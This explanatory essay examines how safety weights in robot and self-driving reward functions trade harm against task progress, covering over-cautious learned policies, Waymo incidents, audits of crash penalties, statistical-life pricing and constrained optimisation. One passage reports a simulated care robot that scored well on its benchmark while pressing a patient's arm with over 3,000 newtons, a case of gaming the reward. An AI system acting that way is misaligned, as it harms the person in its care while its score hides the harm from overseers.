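A heavier safety weight can make a car fail more often. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a simulated car that must recover from a skid and avoid an obstacle. The car succeeded 81.8% of the time with a weight of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on progress. Raising the safety weight to 1.2 reduced the success rate, and so did halving the progress weight, which also makes safety count for relatively more.

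The researchers suggest that the heavier penalty made the car too conservative while it was recovering. A sliding car can't stay safe by doing nothing, so timid steering can end in the crash that the penalty was meant to prevent. But they tested each policy in only 100 episodes, so a difference of a few percentage points between two policies could easily be luck.

### Why a penalty on contact leaves no margin

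A robot can also avoid collisions in training and still pass much too close to obstacles. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a point beyond two pillars with a radius of 30 mm. The pillars were not solid, so the arm could pass through them, with a penalty of 0.2 for every step inside one. The arm couldn't sense the pillars, but they stood in nearly the same places every time, so it could learn their positions from the penalties.

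Hao then multiplied the penalty for contact by 25 and by 50, and also tested the trained arms on thicker pillars. In the table, a safe success means reaching the goal without touching a pillar.

| Penalty per step of contact | Runs | Closest distance, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
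| 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.2, plus a penalty for closeness | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Raising the penalty to 5 did not change the distance. Raising it to 10 increased the average distance by 7.7 mm, but this is only about twice the standard error, and only three of the ten arms kept more than 20 mm away. Hao tested no other values apart from a two-run trial with a penalty of 1, and acknowledges that a still larger penalty might work.

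Neither a path 1 mm from a pillar nor a path 50 mm from it causes any harm, so the safety weight multiplies zero in both cases. Each step lowers the arm's payoff by 0.05, so the shorter path has the higher payoff at every weight.

The pillars in the experiment drifted by up to 15 mm along one axis, so a path that just missed a pillar's usual position would sometimes hit it. Suppose a pillar is equally likely to be anywhere from 15 mm nearer the arm to 15 mm further away. Each extra millimetre between the path and the pillar's usual position then lowers the chance of contact by 1/30, until contact becomes impossible at 15 mm. If the payoff function subtracts P for contact and k for each millimetre of detour, moving further out, up to that limit, raises the expected payoff when P/30 is more than k.

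In this simple model, a light penalty produces no margin and a heavy one produces a margin of 15 mm. Even a penalty of a million leaves the margin at 15 mm, because the training includes no thicker pillars that would require a wider one.

Hao's remedy was to penalize the arm for coming within 80 mm of a pillar, with a larger penalty the closer it came. The penalty is 0.24 per step at a distance of 48 mm and 1.15 at 10 mm. All 30 arms trained this way still succeeded more than half the time with the thickest pillars. However, their paths were about 19% longer, and at the end of training they reached the goal 93.5% of the time, compared with 99.0% for arms without the penalty.

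Knox and colleagues criticised designers for penalising behaviour that is only correlated with harm, and closeness is one such behaviour. Here, penalising closeness is useful because it protects against a danger that was absent from training. With pillars of the original size, the penalty made no significant difference to safe success.

### The robot that wouldn't press the button

The opposite failure appeared in a simulated task in which a robot arm has to press a button inside a box. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) penalised the arm for touching any part of the box except the button. When they greatly increased this penalty, arms trained with Domino, an existing learning method, touched nothing and had final returns close to zero. The test used five random seeds.

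An arm that pressed the button without hitting the box would have incurred no penalty, so a perfect optimiser would still have pressed it at any safety weight. The arms had learned to keep away because they kept hitting the box while they were still clumsy.

Even the original penalty was substantial compared with the reward. An arm that has pushed the button down by two centimetres receives a reward of 0.05 per step, while a 20-newton bump against the box brings a penalty of about 0.15. Braun and colleagues found that even before they raised the penalty, an exploration method based on random noise also tended to produce arms that left the button alone. The noise made the arms hit the box so often that staying away gave a higher payoff.

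The arithmetic is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose an attempt at a task earns 10 if it succeeds and causes one unit of harm if it fails. A robot that succeeds with probability p gets an average payoff of

10p − w(1 − p)

for each attempt, and it gets 0 for standing still. Attempting the task is better only if w is below 10p/(1 − p).

| Chance of success p | Heaviest weight at which trying beats standing still |
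|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 190 |

At a weight of 10, a skilled robot with p = 0.95 averages 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 per attempt, so the weight is reasonable for a trained robot. A beginner with p = 0.1 averages 1 − 9 = −8. The learning algorithm therefore makes attempts rarer, so the robot loses the practice that would have improved it, and its payoff settles at 0 instead of the 9 it could have reached.

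Raising the weight from 10 to 20 would lower the skilled robot's payoff only slightly, to 8.5. For a robot that is still learning, the same change would raise the skill level at which trying becomes worthwhile from p = 0.5 to p = 0.67. Task success can therefore collapse across a sweep of weights for reasons unrelated to how much performance must be given up for safety.

### Raising the weight gradually

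The designer could fix this by starting with a light weight and increasing it as the robot improves. In the example, a weight of 1 would let the beginner practise, and the designer could raise it to 10 once the robot succeeded more than half the time. If the designer raised it earlier, at p = 0.3, the robot would go back to standing still.

The gradual schedule in *When Robots Say No* would start too high for this beginner. With a final weight of 10, it would begin at 6, and the robot would get 1 − 5.4 = −4.4 per attempt, so it would still learn to do nothing. The schedule also raises the weight according to the number of training steps, which could be too fast for a slow learner. Tying the weight to the robot's success rate would be safer.

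*Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simpler, single-step version. The robot first learns to find objects without any collision penalty, while a separate part of the software learns to predict collisions from camera images. The researchers then freeze the predictor and switch the penalty on. They chose this order to keep the robot from becoming too cautious.

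Starting with a light safety weight means the robot hits more things while it learns. That hardly matters in a simulator, but it is a serious drawback for a robot that practises in somebody's kitchen.

Braun and colleagues kept the arm from getting stuck without reducing the penalty. Before ordinary training, their method searches for a variety of complete arm movements that score well. Half of each later training batch comes from the best of these movements, so the arm always has successful presses to learn from. Under the raised penalty, the method's returns fell, but every policy still pressed the button. This is strong evidence that Domino's arms were stuck, since a far better policy existed under the same payoff function.

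Another common measure is a penalty for elapsed time. *GLST* (2026) includes a small fixed penalty per step to discourage a navigating robot from standing still. If standing still for a whole run in the example carried a total penalty of 5, the beginner would keep trying at any weight up to about 6.7 instead of 1.1. But if a collision ends the run, the robot can also avoid further time penalties by crashing, as in the smallest example of Nangue Tasse and colleagues.

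### Safe robots that don't arrive

The problem is harder for two robots joined by a load, since each can drag the other into a wall. In *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lei, Bi and colleagues (2026) simulated two four-legged robots carrying an object through a gate 1.5 metres wide. They weighted collisions at 5, moving forward at 1 and reaching the destination at 10, and tested each of five training methods in 30 trials.

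With the two methods that only subtracted a penalty from the reward, the robots collided in 83% and 90% of trials and arrived safely in the rest, so none of the failures came from too much caution. Of the three methods that set a limit on harm, one led to no collisions, but the robots reached the destination in only two of 30 trials. With Lei and colleagues' own method, which divides the allowed harm between the two robots, they arrived every time without a collision.

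Lei and colleagues warn that robots may wander instead of advancing when the safety weight is large, but they didn't vary the weight, so their experiment can't show at what weight this would begin. It does show that two methods can avoid every collision yet differ greatly in how often they finish the job. Poor coordination, rather than danger at the gate, accounted for nearly all the task value lost by the robots that never arrived. Thirty trials without a collision are also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 10%, which would be far too high for robots working among people.

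### The freezing robot problem

A robot can also stand still because of how it plans. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. In a dense crowd, the planner predicts where everyone might go, finds every way forward too dangerous, and stops.

Suppose ten people stand between a robot and the exit, and the planner assigns each an independent 20% chance of getting in the way. The chance that nobody does is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the predicted chance of hitting somebody is 89%. The prediction is the same a second later, so the robot keeps waiting, although in reality most people would step aside for it.

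Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each person separately would not be enough, because in a dense crowd there may be no free path until people make room. The planner has to predict how people will respond to the robot. Trautman and Krause therefore modeled the robot and the crowd together.

The robots that avoided the button had learned the wrong policy, which more practice or better examples could have corrected. A freezing robot, by contrast, may be following its payoff function perfectly, given its predictions. Lowering its safety weight would get it moving, but it would also take more risks with people who really are in the way, such as a child who hasn't seen it.

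In the driving tests in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a rule-based planner caused fewer collisions than a learned driver but reached its goal far less often. The planner, called PDM, assumes that other cars will keep their current speed and direction. In interactive scenarios with ordinary simulated traffic, it reached its goal in 24.8% and caused a collision in 1.7%. The learned driver reached the goal in 80.2% and caused a collision in 4.0%.

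The researchers then combined the two, so that the learned driver suggested manoeuvres whenever PDM found none that it classed as valid. This hybrid reached the goal in 76.7% of scenarios, three times as often as PDM, and caused a collision in 0.8%, a lower rate than PDM's. It did worse in these scenarios when it planned more than about a second ahead. The researchers attribute this to the fixed predictions, which ignore how other drivers react and so favour overly cautious manoeuvres.

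Assertive driving is safe only as long as other people respond to it, and the hybrid did much worse when the other cars replayed recorded human journeys and couldn't react. It then caused a collision in 11.5% of scenarios, against 3.1% for PDM.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has had complaints about both cautious and assertive driving. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department objected to driverless cars from Waymo and its rival Cruise that stopped in the road and obstructed fire engines. In late 2025, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to serve all of San Francisco, where the streets get very busy.

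By then people were also complaining that the cars broke traffic rules. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped one for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars passing stopped school buses at least 19 times, and Waymo recalled its software that December. The new driving style did not necessarily cause these incidents, since a car can also pass a school bus because it has misread the situation.

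The cars could also still be too cautious. When a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights on December 20, 2025, some cars stopped at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. A request from one car causes little trouble, but hundreds of cars asked at once and had to wait.

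Waymo compared more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving and found 82% fewer injury crashes, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Those miles come from both before and after the cars became more assertive, so the overall figure can't show whether the change made them more dangerous. The comparison also leaves out harms such as delaying a fire engine.

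On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

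Waymo has not published a safety weight or said whether its software uses a single number for this. The company could have made its cars more assertive by lowering a penalty on risk or by rewarding progress more. It could also have improved the cars' predictions of when other drivers will give way, which might have made the cars faster without making anyone less safe.

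## What price on harm does a given weight imply?

Researchers often publish their whole payoff function, so readers can work out how much risk it allows. They do this by finding the indifference point, the probability of success at which the function rates a risky action and a safe alternative equally. Knox and colleagues used this method to check reward functions for self-driving cars.

### From a penalty to a crash rate

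Suppose a car can stay parked or set off on a trip, which it either completes or ends by crashing. Let G be the total payoff of each outcome and p the probability of success. Driving and parking are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

If a completed 10 km trip is worth 10, staying parked is worth 0 and a trip that ends in a crash is worth −90, then the break-even chance of arriving is p = 90/100 = 0.9. A car that maximises expected payoff sets off whenever its chance of arriving is above 90%.

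Knox and colleagues convert p into a distance, which is easier to compare with human driving. They assume that a crash happens halfway through a trip, so each crash comes with p/(1 − p) completed trips and half of another:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

In the example, this is (9 + 0.5) × 10 = 95 km. A commuter who drives 10 km each way would crash about once a week.

Suppose the designer wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive a million kilometres per collision. The bracket must then equal 100,000, so p/(1 − p) is 99,999.5. Since parking is worth 0, this ratio is also the loss from a crash divided by the value of a completed trip. A trip that ends in a crash must therefore be worth −999,995 instead of −90.

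If the car earns its reward evenly, at one point per kilometre, it has already earned 5 points when it crashes halfway, so the crash penalty itself is 95 in the first case and 1,000,000 in the second. Dividing the penalty by the reward per kilometre directly gives the number of kilometres per collision. If expected harm C counts crashes, the penalty is the safety weight w.

The shortcut fails if the car earns its 10 points only on arrival, however long the trip. With −90 for a crash, the indifference point is still a 90% chance of avoiding one, which means 19 km per collision on a 2 km trip and 950 km on a 100 km trip. Driving on the short trip can therefore be fifty times as dangerous per kilometre for the same expected payoff.

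The indifference point also depends on the value of staying parked. If the designer penalises standing still so that a parked car scores −50, the indifference point falls to 40/100 = 0.4, and the car sets off even when it will probably crash. If a parked car scores below −90, the car sets off even when a crash is certain.

An indifference point describes the worst driving that still earns more than staying parked, which may be much worse than the driving a car learns. With a penalty of 95, a car would still drive safely if that didn't reduce its other rewards, but it would give up very little of them for safety. Cutting the chance of a crash from 1 in 10,000 trips to 1 in 100,000 raises its expected payoff by 95 × 0.00009 = 0.0086 points, which it could also earn by driving nine metres further. With a penalty of a million, the same improvement is worth 90 points, or nine completed trips.

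Similar arithmetic works for robots that aren't cars. In Hao's experiment, touching a pillar for one step reduced the robot arm's payoff as much as four steps of delay under the lightest contact penalty and 200 under the heaviest. These figures come from dividing each contact penalty by the penalty for one step of delay.

### The 2021 audit

Knox and colleagues could test nine published reward functions in this way. Seven of them gave a higher total to a trip that ended in a crash halfway than to staying parked. A car that maximised one of these seven would set off even if it were certain to crash halfway.

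The other two ranked the outcomes correctly but still allowed far too much risk. Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates that the functions allowed with the rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. They estimated that rate by multiplying the crash rate for all drivers of that age by 37. Even the most cautious of the nine functions favoured driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

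A crash can outscore parking if the points for progress before the crash exceed the crash penalty. Penalties for delay can have the same effect. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car behind a stationary obstacle, where the penalty for waiting can grow until driving into the obstacle loses fewer points.

The comparison with teenagers is rough because the human figures cover only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator may count scrapes that nobody would report. One of the nine functions was also for a racing game. But even if only one in a hundred simulated collisions were serious enough to report, the most cautious function would still allow twenty times as many crashes as drunk teenagers have.

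A better defence of light penalties is that heavy ones can stop a car from learning to drive at all, much as they led the robot arms to leave the button alone. Knox and colleagues accept this, but they would use a light penalty only as a temporary training aid and raise it to its true value as the car improves. However, eight of the ten papers they studied most closely mixed training aids into the reward, and none of the eight separated the aids from the actual goal.

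All eight teams that described their process relied on trial and error, which is also unlikely to produce a suitable weight. Someone watching a simulated car will soon notice if it crashes every 95 km. It is much harder to tell a car that crashes every 100,000 km from one that crashes every million km, because driving a million kilometres at 50 km/h takes 20,000 hours, or more than two years without stopping.

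### Checks since then

Three years later, Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed driving rewards and found no comprehensive framework for validating them. The closest was a set of manual checks by Knox and colleagues, some of which Abouelazm's group considered impractical for a task as complex as driving. Researchers still often tuned weights by hand, without clear guidelines. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that most earlier work relied on expert knowledge to set the weights.

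*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that collision penalties are among the most common terms in these rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues found these penalties hard to interpret because their effect depends on the size of all the other terms. The size of a collision penalty already acts as a weight, so Abouelazm and colleagues are not quite right when they criticise papers that simply add the terms together for giving safety the same weight as progress.

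Their complaint about severity is stronger. The simplest penalties are the same for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, so no single crash rate could be right for both. One remedy they discuss makes the penalty proportional to v² + 0.5, where v is the car's speed. With v in metres per second, the penalty for a crash at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) is 44 times the penalty for one at 2 m/s.

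*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between distributions of outcomes, which could include gambles like the choice between driving and parking. The result is unreliable if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes, which can easily happen with risks as small as 1 in 100,000.

Other researchers have automated the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, another program trains a robot on it, and the language model revises the function based on the results. Most of the functions are weighted sums, and the later revisions mainly adjust the weights.

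One of these systems trained a simulated care robot to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored at least 75% on the benchmark's reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons. That is roughly the weight of 300 kg, and sixty times the force limit in *ContactRL*. Whatever the benchmark subtracts for excessive force was evidently too little. People watching the robot might not have noticed the problem either, because force is hard to see on video. In the care tasks, people's ratings of whether the robot had succeeded correlated only weakly with the benchmark scores, at 0.36.

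### Weights in two ethical controllers

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, designed a controller that takes over a self-driving car when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It then chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Its default training reward is

0.3 × base reward + 0.7 × learned reward

The base reward encodes safety constraints. The learned reward comes from a model trained on people's judgements about which of two manoeuvres was more ethical. Mbrice and colleagues gave the learned reward a weight of 0.7 to make human preferences the dominant signal, but the weights alone can't ensure that. Their software keeps the learned reward between −3 and 3, so switching from one manoeuvre to another changes its contribution by at most 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. A difference of 14 in the base reward would match that maximum, and they do not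 give the base reward's scale.

The learned reward does seem to have had a strong influence. Trained with it, the controller chose the manoeuvre with the fewest casualties in only 42.5% of test scenarios, compared with a peak of 90.3% without human feedback. Mbrice and colleagues attribute this to the people giving feedback, who rewarded self-sacrifice. But only two people gave feedback, and a preference for self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain why the controller never swerved left, which was the casualty-minimising choice in half the scenarios. The experiment also compared only training with and without the feedback, so it gives no reason to prefer 0.7 to, say, 0.5.

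An optional third term subtracts 100 if the car swerves and injures a pedestrian. It is meant to represent Kant's principle that one must never use people merely as a means. Mbrice and colleagues made the penalty large relative to any reward the car could earn, so that it would never choose such a swerve. This probably works at the default weights. Staying on course never incurs the penalty, so 100 only has to exceed the most that swerving could gain. The learned reward contributes at most 4.2 to that gain, and at those weights the base reward would have to favour swerving by about 320 to make up the rest of the 100.

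The claim that the penalty works under any weighting is too strong, because a large enough weight on the base reward would overcome it. The size of the penalty is not a price on an injury either. If the base reward were the same for all three manoeuvres, penalties of 5 and 5,000 would produce the same behaviour. The penalty is also the same whether the car hits one pedestrian or five.

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, built a filter for robot arms. A language model reads a description of a task and estimates the probability q that it is unsafe. The filter then calculates a risk score and moves the arm to a safe position if the score reaches a threshold. The score is

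0.6q + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

Uncertainty is 1 minus the larger of q and 1 − q, and variance measures how far apart those two probabilities are. The researchers justify the weights only by saying they set them "empirically", and they report no alternatives.

These weights hardly matter, because all three terms depend only on q. With the usual formula for sample variance, the score increases throughout, from 0.1 at q = 0 to 0.4 at q = 0.5 and 0.7 at q = 1. Stopping at a score of 0.4 is therefore the same as stopping at q = 0.5. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and an adjusted threshold, the arm would stop for exactly the same tasks.

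The threshold determines how harm is traded off against needless stops, and the researchers never state its value. Let H be the harm from letting an unsafe task go ahead, D the harm from stopping an acceptable one, and q the probability that the task is unsafe. Stopping is better when qH is more than (1 − q)D. A threshold of q = 0.5 treats an unsafe action and a needless stop as equally bad. A designer who thinks the unsafe action is 99 times worse should set the threshold for stopping the arm at q = 0.01.

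In tests on examples held back from training, the language model missed 419 of 1,285 unsafe descriptions and wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones. Missing a third of the unsafe ones is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the filter as conservative. A lower threshold would catch more of them but would also cause more needless stops.

### Pricing harm in money

Designers could instead start from a price on harm and calculate the weight. For deaths, Knox and colleagues point to the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, the value is $14.2 million.

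That is the current American figure, in 2025 dollars, from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). The 2012 figure was $9.1 million, and it has since risen with prices and real incomes.

The department also puts a price on time, partly because safety rules sometimes slow travel, as the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* explains. Dividing one price by the other gives a safety weight in minutes of delay per death. Both prices must be in the same year's dollars. For 2023, the US Department of Transportation (2024) recommended $13.2 million for a death and $21.10 for an hour of one person's travel:

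w = 13,200,000/21.10 × 60 ≈ 37.5 million minutes

This is about 71 years of delay, close to a lifetime. The same guidance also puts a monetary value on injuries, which gives a weight for each level of harm.

| Harm to one person in a crash | Price in 2023 dollars | Equivalent delay for one person |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 5,300 | 15,000 minutes |
| Possible injury | 118,000 | 336,000 minutes |
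| Non-incapacitating injury | 246,900 | 702,000 minutes |
| Incapacitating injury | 1,254,700 | 3.6 million minutes |
| Death | 13,200,000 | 37.5 million minutes |

Suppose a driverless taxi with one passenger slows from 50 to 40 km/h for a kilometre past a school. The trip takes 0.3 minutes longer. Counting only deaths, slowing down is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a death by more than 0.3 in 37.5 million, or 1 in 125 million.

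The first crash penalty also looks low in dollars. If each kilometre of the trip is worth a dollar to the passenger, a penalty of 95 points values a crash at $95, while the department values a crash that damages only property at $9,500. A penalty of a million points comes to $1 million, about three times the department's figure of $329,500 for an average injury crash but far below its $14.8 million for a fatal one.

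The weight also depends on the price of time. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists a federal value of $21.80 an hour for personal travel in 2024, up from $19.40 in 2023. The value of a statistical life rose by a smaller percentage, from $13.2 million to $13.7 million, so the weight for personal travel fell from 40.8 million to 37.7 million minutes. The current value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, would give the same weight as in 2024 if an hour were now worth $22.60.

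### Objections to the figure

Estimates of the value of a statistical life are imprecise. The US Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) set it at $5.8 million but required analysts to repeat their calculations at $3.2 million and $8.4 million. Robot designers could do the same. If the robot takes the same route at both ends of the range, the imprecision doesn't matter for that choice. The top of the range is also only 2.6 times the bottom, whereas the most cautious reward function in the audit was off by a factor of at least 2,000.

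Rich people can pay more to avoid a risk, which may also seem unfair. A robot that priced each life separately would have a reason to drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods. The department uses the same national average for everyone, which removes that reason within one country. A manufacturer that used each country's own average would still put a lower price on lives in poorer countries. The difference would be smaller in minutes than in money, because the department's price of time is a percentage of income. If both prices were proportional to income, the weight in minutes would be the same everywhere.

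A more serious difficulty is that the figure is based on small risks. Someone who would accept $142 for a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying would probably not accept $7.1 million for a 50% risk. The figure is reasonable for most of a robot's decisions, such as how fast to pass a school, because the risks are small. It is of little use when a robot is about to hit someone, and a designer would need a higher price or a separate limit on the risk for those cases.

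The people who benefit may not be the people in danger. A faster taxi saves its passenger time, while much of the added risk falls on pedestrians. In its guidance, the department acknowledges that a project with a net benefit can leave some people worse off, and recommends analysing this separately. The price of a death can help set the safety weight w, but it doesn't settle how to weigh passengers against other people, or whether it is right to trade their safety for time at all.

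Even with an agreed price, the decision to slow the taxi outside the school would depend on whether slowing down reduces the chance of a death by more than 1 in 125 million. No practical number of test drives could measure such a small difference directly. Engineers would have to estimate it from crash statistics and research on how speed affects injuries, and an estimate ten times too low would have the same effect as dividing the weight by ten.

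## How does a weight differ from a fixed limit?

A designer who sets a safety weight decides how much gain in task performance justifies a given amount of harm, so the harm the robot causes depends on how much it can gain. With a fixed limit, the designer decides how much harm to allow, and the performance the robot gives up to stay within the limit varies with the situation. In some problems a weight can produce the same behaviour as a limit, but in others no weight can.

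### The price hidden in a limit

The constrained problem is to

maximise V subject to C ≤ d

where d is the limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, state the problem this way for their benchmark of simulated robots, and so does most research on safe reinforcement learning.

The standard way to solve it is to charge the robot for any harm above the limit and credit it for any harm below. The robot then maximises

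V − λ(C − d)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The term λd is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. For any given λ, the robot behaves exactly as it would with the payoff V − wC and w = λ.

For example, the robot that chose its own speed v had a travel time of 1/v and an expected harm of 0.5v². If its expected harm is limited to 0.125, it may drive at up to 0.5, and it drives at 0.5 because going slower would waste time. A limit of d allows a speed of up to √(2d), so the best task value is −1/√(2d). The slope of this value with respect to d is (2d)^(−3/2), which is 8 at d = 0.125. Loosening the limit by 0.001 would therefore save the robot about 0.008 units of time. The same robot also drove at 0.5 when it had a weight of 8 and no limit.

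To see why the two numbers agree, let V*(d) be the best task value under a limit of d. Suppose that its graph bends downwards, so that the tangent at d is never below the curve. If the tangent has slope λ, then for any other limit d′

V*(d′) ≤ V*(d) + λ(d′ − d)

and rearranging gives

V*(d′) − λd′ ≤ V*(d) − λd

The left-hand side is the highest payoff any policy with harm d′ could have at weight λ, so no policy has a higher payoff at that weight than the solution to the constrained problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove this for convex problems, which are roughly problems where a compromise between two options is never worse than the average of the two. If the robot would stay within the limit anyway, loosening the limit gains nothing and the multiplier is zero.

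This doesn't help a designer who wants to know the right weight in advance, since the 8 came from solving the constrained problem first.

Every positive weight, on the other hand, corresponds to some limit. Suppose a policy with harm C₀ has the best payoff at a positive weight w. A policy with no more harm and a higher task value would have a better payoff, so there can't be one. The chosen policy is therefore also the best under a limit of C₀. The reverse, that some positive weight can select any policy a limit can, holds only in problems like that of the speeding robot.

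### A problem that no weight can solve

Ramirez and colleagues give a small example where it fails, adapted from work by Jonas Degrave and Ira Korshunova. The designer chooses a number x between 0 and π/2. The loss to minimise is cos x, while sin x represents harm and must not exceed a cap. The loss falls as x rises, so with a cap of 0.6 the best choice is the largest x allowed, about 0.64, where the loss is 0.8.

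A designer who used a weight c instead would minimise cos x + c sin x. The table gives this sum at the right answer and at both ends of the range.

| Weight c | x = 0 | x = 0.64 | x = π/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The lowest sum is always at one end of the range. A weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the cap, while a weight above 1 gives x = 0, where there is no harm but the loss is at its maximum. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same happens for every cap between 0 and 1.

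The Lagrange multiplier for a cap of 0.6 is 0.75, but even that weight fails. At c = 0.75 the slope of the sum is zero at x = 0.64, as the theory requires, but the sum is at its maximum there, so the right answer has the worst score in the whole range.

On a graph of loss against harm, the options form a quarter circle that bulges away from the corner where both are low. No weight selected the delivery robot's middle route for the same reason. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a designer can't easily check for this shape beforehand, because finding the trade-off near the limit means solving the constrained problem.

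Choosing x at random would avoid this problem. Picking π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise gives an average harm of 0.6 and an average loss of 0.4, which is half the loss of the best single choice. But randomizing doesn't help someone who needs one value of x, such as the length of a robot's arm.

### What a limit on average harm permits

Suppose the delivery robot has a harm limit of 2. If it must always take the same route, it takes the middle one, which has a task value of 5 and an expected harm of 2. If it may choose at random, it can toss a fair coin to choose between the fast and slow routes, which raises the average task value to 7 with the same expected harm.

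At w = 1.5 those two routes tie, so only the limit settles how often the robot takes each. A robot that takes the fast route with probability p has an expected harm of 4p, so a limit of d gives p = d/4 and a task value of

4 + 6 × d/4 = 4 + 1.5d

Each extra unit of permitted harm adds 1.5 units of task value, so the multiplier is 1.5 for every limit between 0 and 4, whether the robot crosses the square once a month or nearly every day. Someone who knew only the multiplier would know how much task value an extra unit of harm adds, but not how much harm there was in total.

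A limit on average harm guarantees little on any given day, since it makes the square no safer on mornings when the robot takes the fast route. A robot could even use harmless trips to make room for a dangerous one. For example, four night deliveries with no expected harm and one trip past a school with an expected harm of 10 have an average of 2.

A designer can instead require every trip to have an expected harm of at most 2. This forbids the fast route altogether, so the robot takes the middle one and earns 5. The stricter rule reduces task value by two units per delivery, which seems reasonable for a limit that holds on every trip. The limit still applies only to expected harm, so a designer who wants to rule out a rare but serious injury has to limit its probability separately or block the actions that could lead to it.

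### Letting the software find the weight

Most software for constrained problems starts with a multiplier of zero and adjusts it during training. After each round, it applies the rule

new λ = λ + η(C − d), or 0 if that is negative

where the step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the robot is over the limit and falls while the robot is under it. An ordinary safety weight is the special case η = 0, as Ramirez and colleagues note.

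The table applies this rule to the delivery robot with a limit of 2 and a step size of 0.5, assuming the robot always takes the best single route at the current multiplier.

| Round | Multiplier | Route | Expected harm | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Fast | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Slow | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Fast | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | Slow | 0 | 1 |

From the second round on, the robot alternates between the two routes, so its harm averages 2 and its task value 7, the same as with the coin toss. But engineers usually keep the policy from the end of training, which here always takes the fast route or always takes the slow one, depending on when they stop. With a smaller step size, the multiplier would stay closer to 1.5, but the robot would still alternate.

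Real learners change their policies gradually, so damping the multiplier can often make them settle. A common method uses a PID controller, borrowed from engineering, that responds to the current excess of harm, the excess accumulated over time and how fast the excess is changing. Ordinary updates fail on the cosine problem, but Ramirez and colleagues used a damped controller of this kind and reached the right x at every cap they tried. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a controller that also estimates outside disturbances and corrects for them. It reduced the oscillation further, though only in simulation.

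In practice, a learned multiplier is useful mainly because it saves training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to work with half of its connections removed. Searching for the right weight took seven full training runs, two to bracket the answer and five to narrow it down. A learned multiplier can hit such a target in one run, and in their timings it made each run only about 2% to 5% slower.

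They also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 hit the target. The classifier was then 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the weight that came closest to the target.

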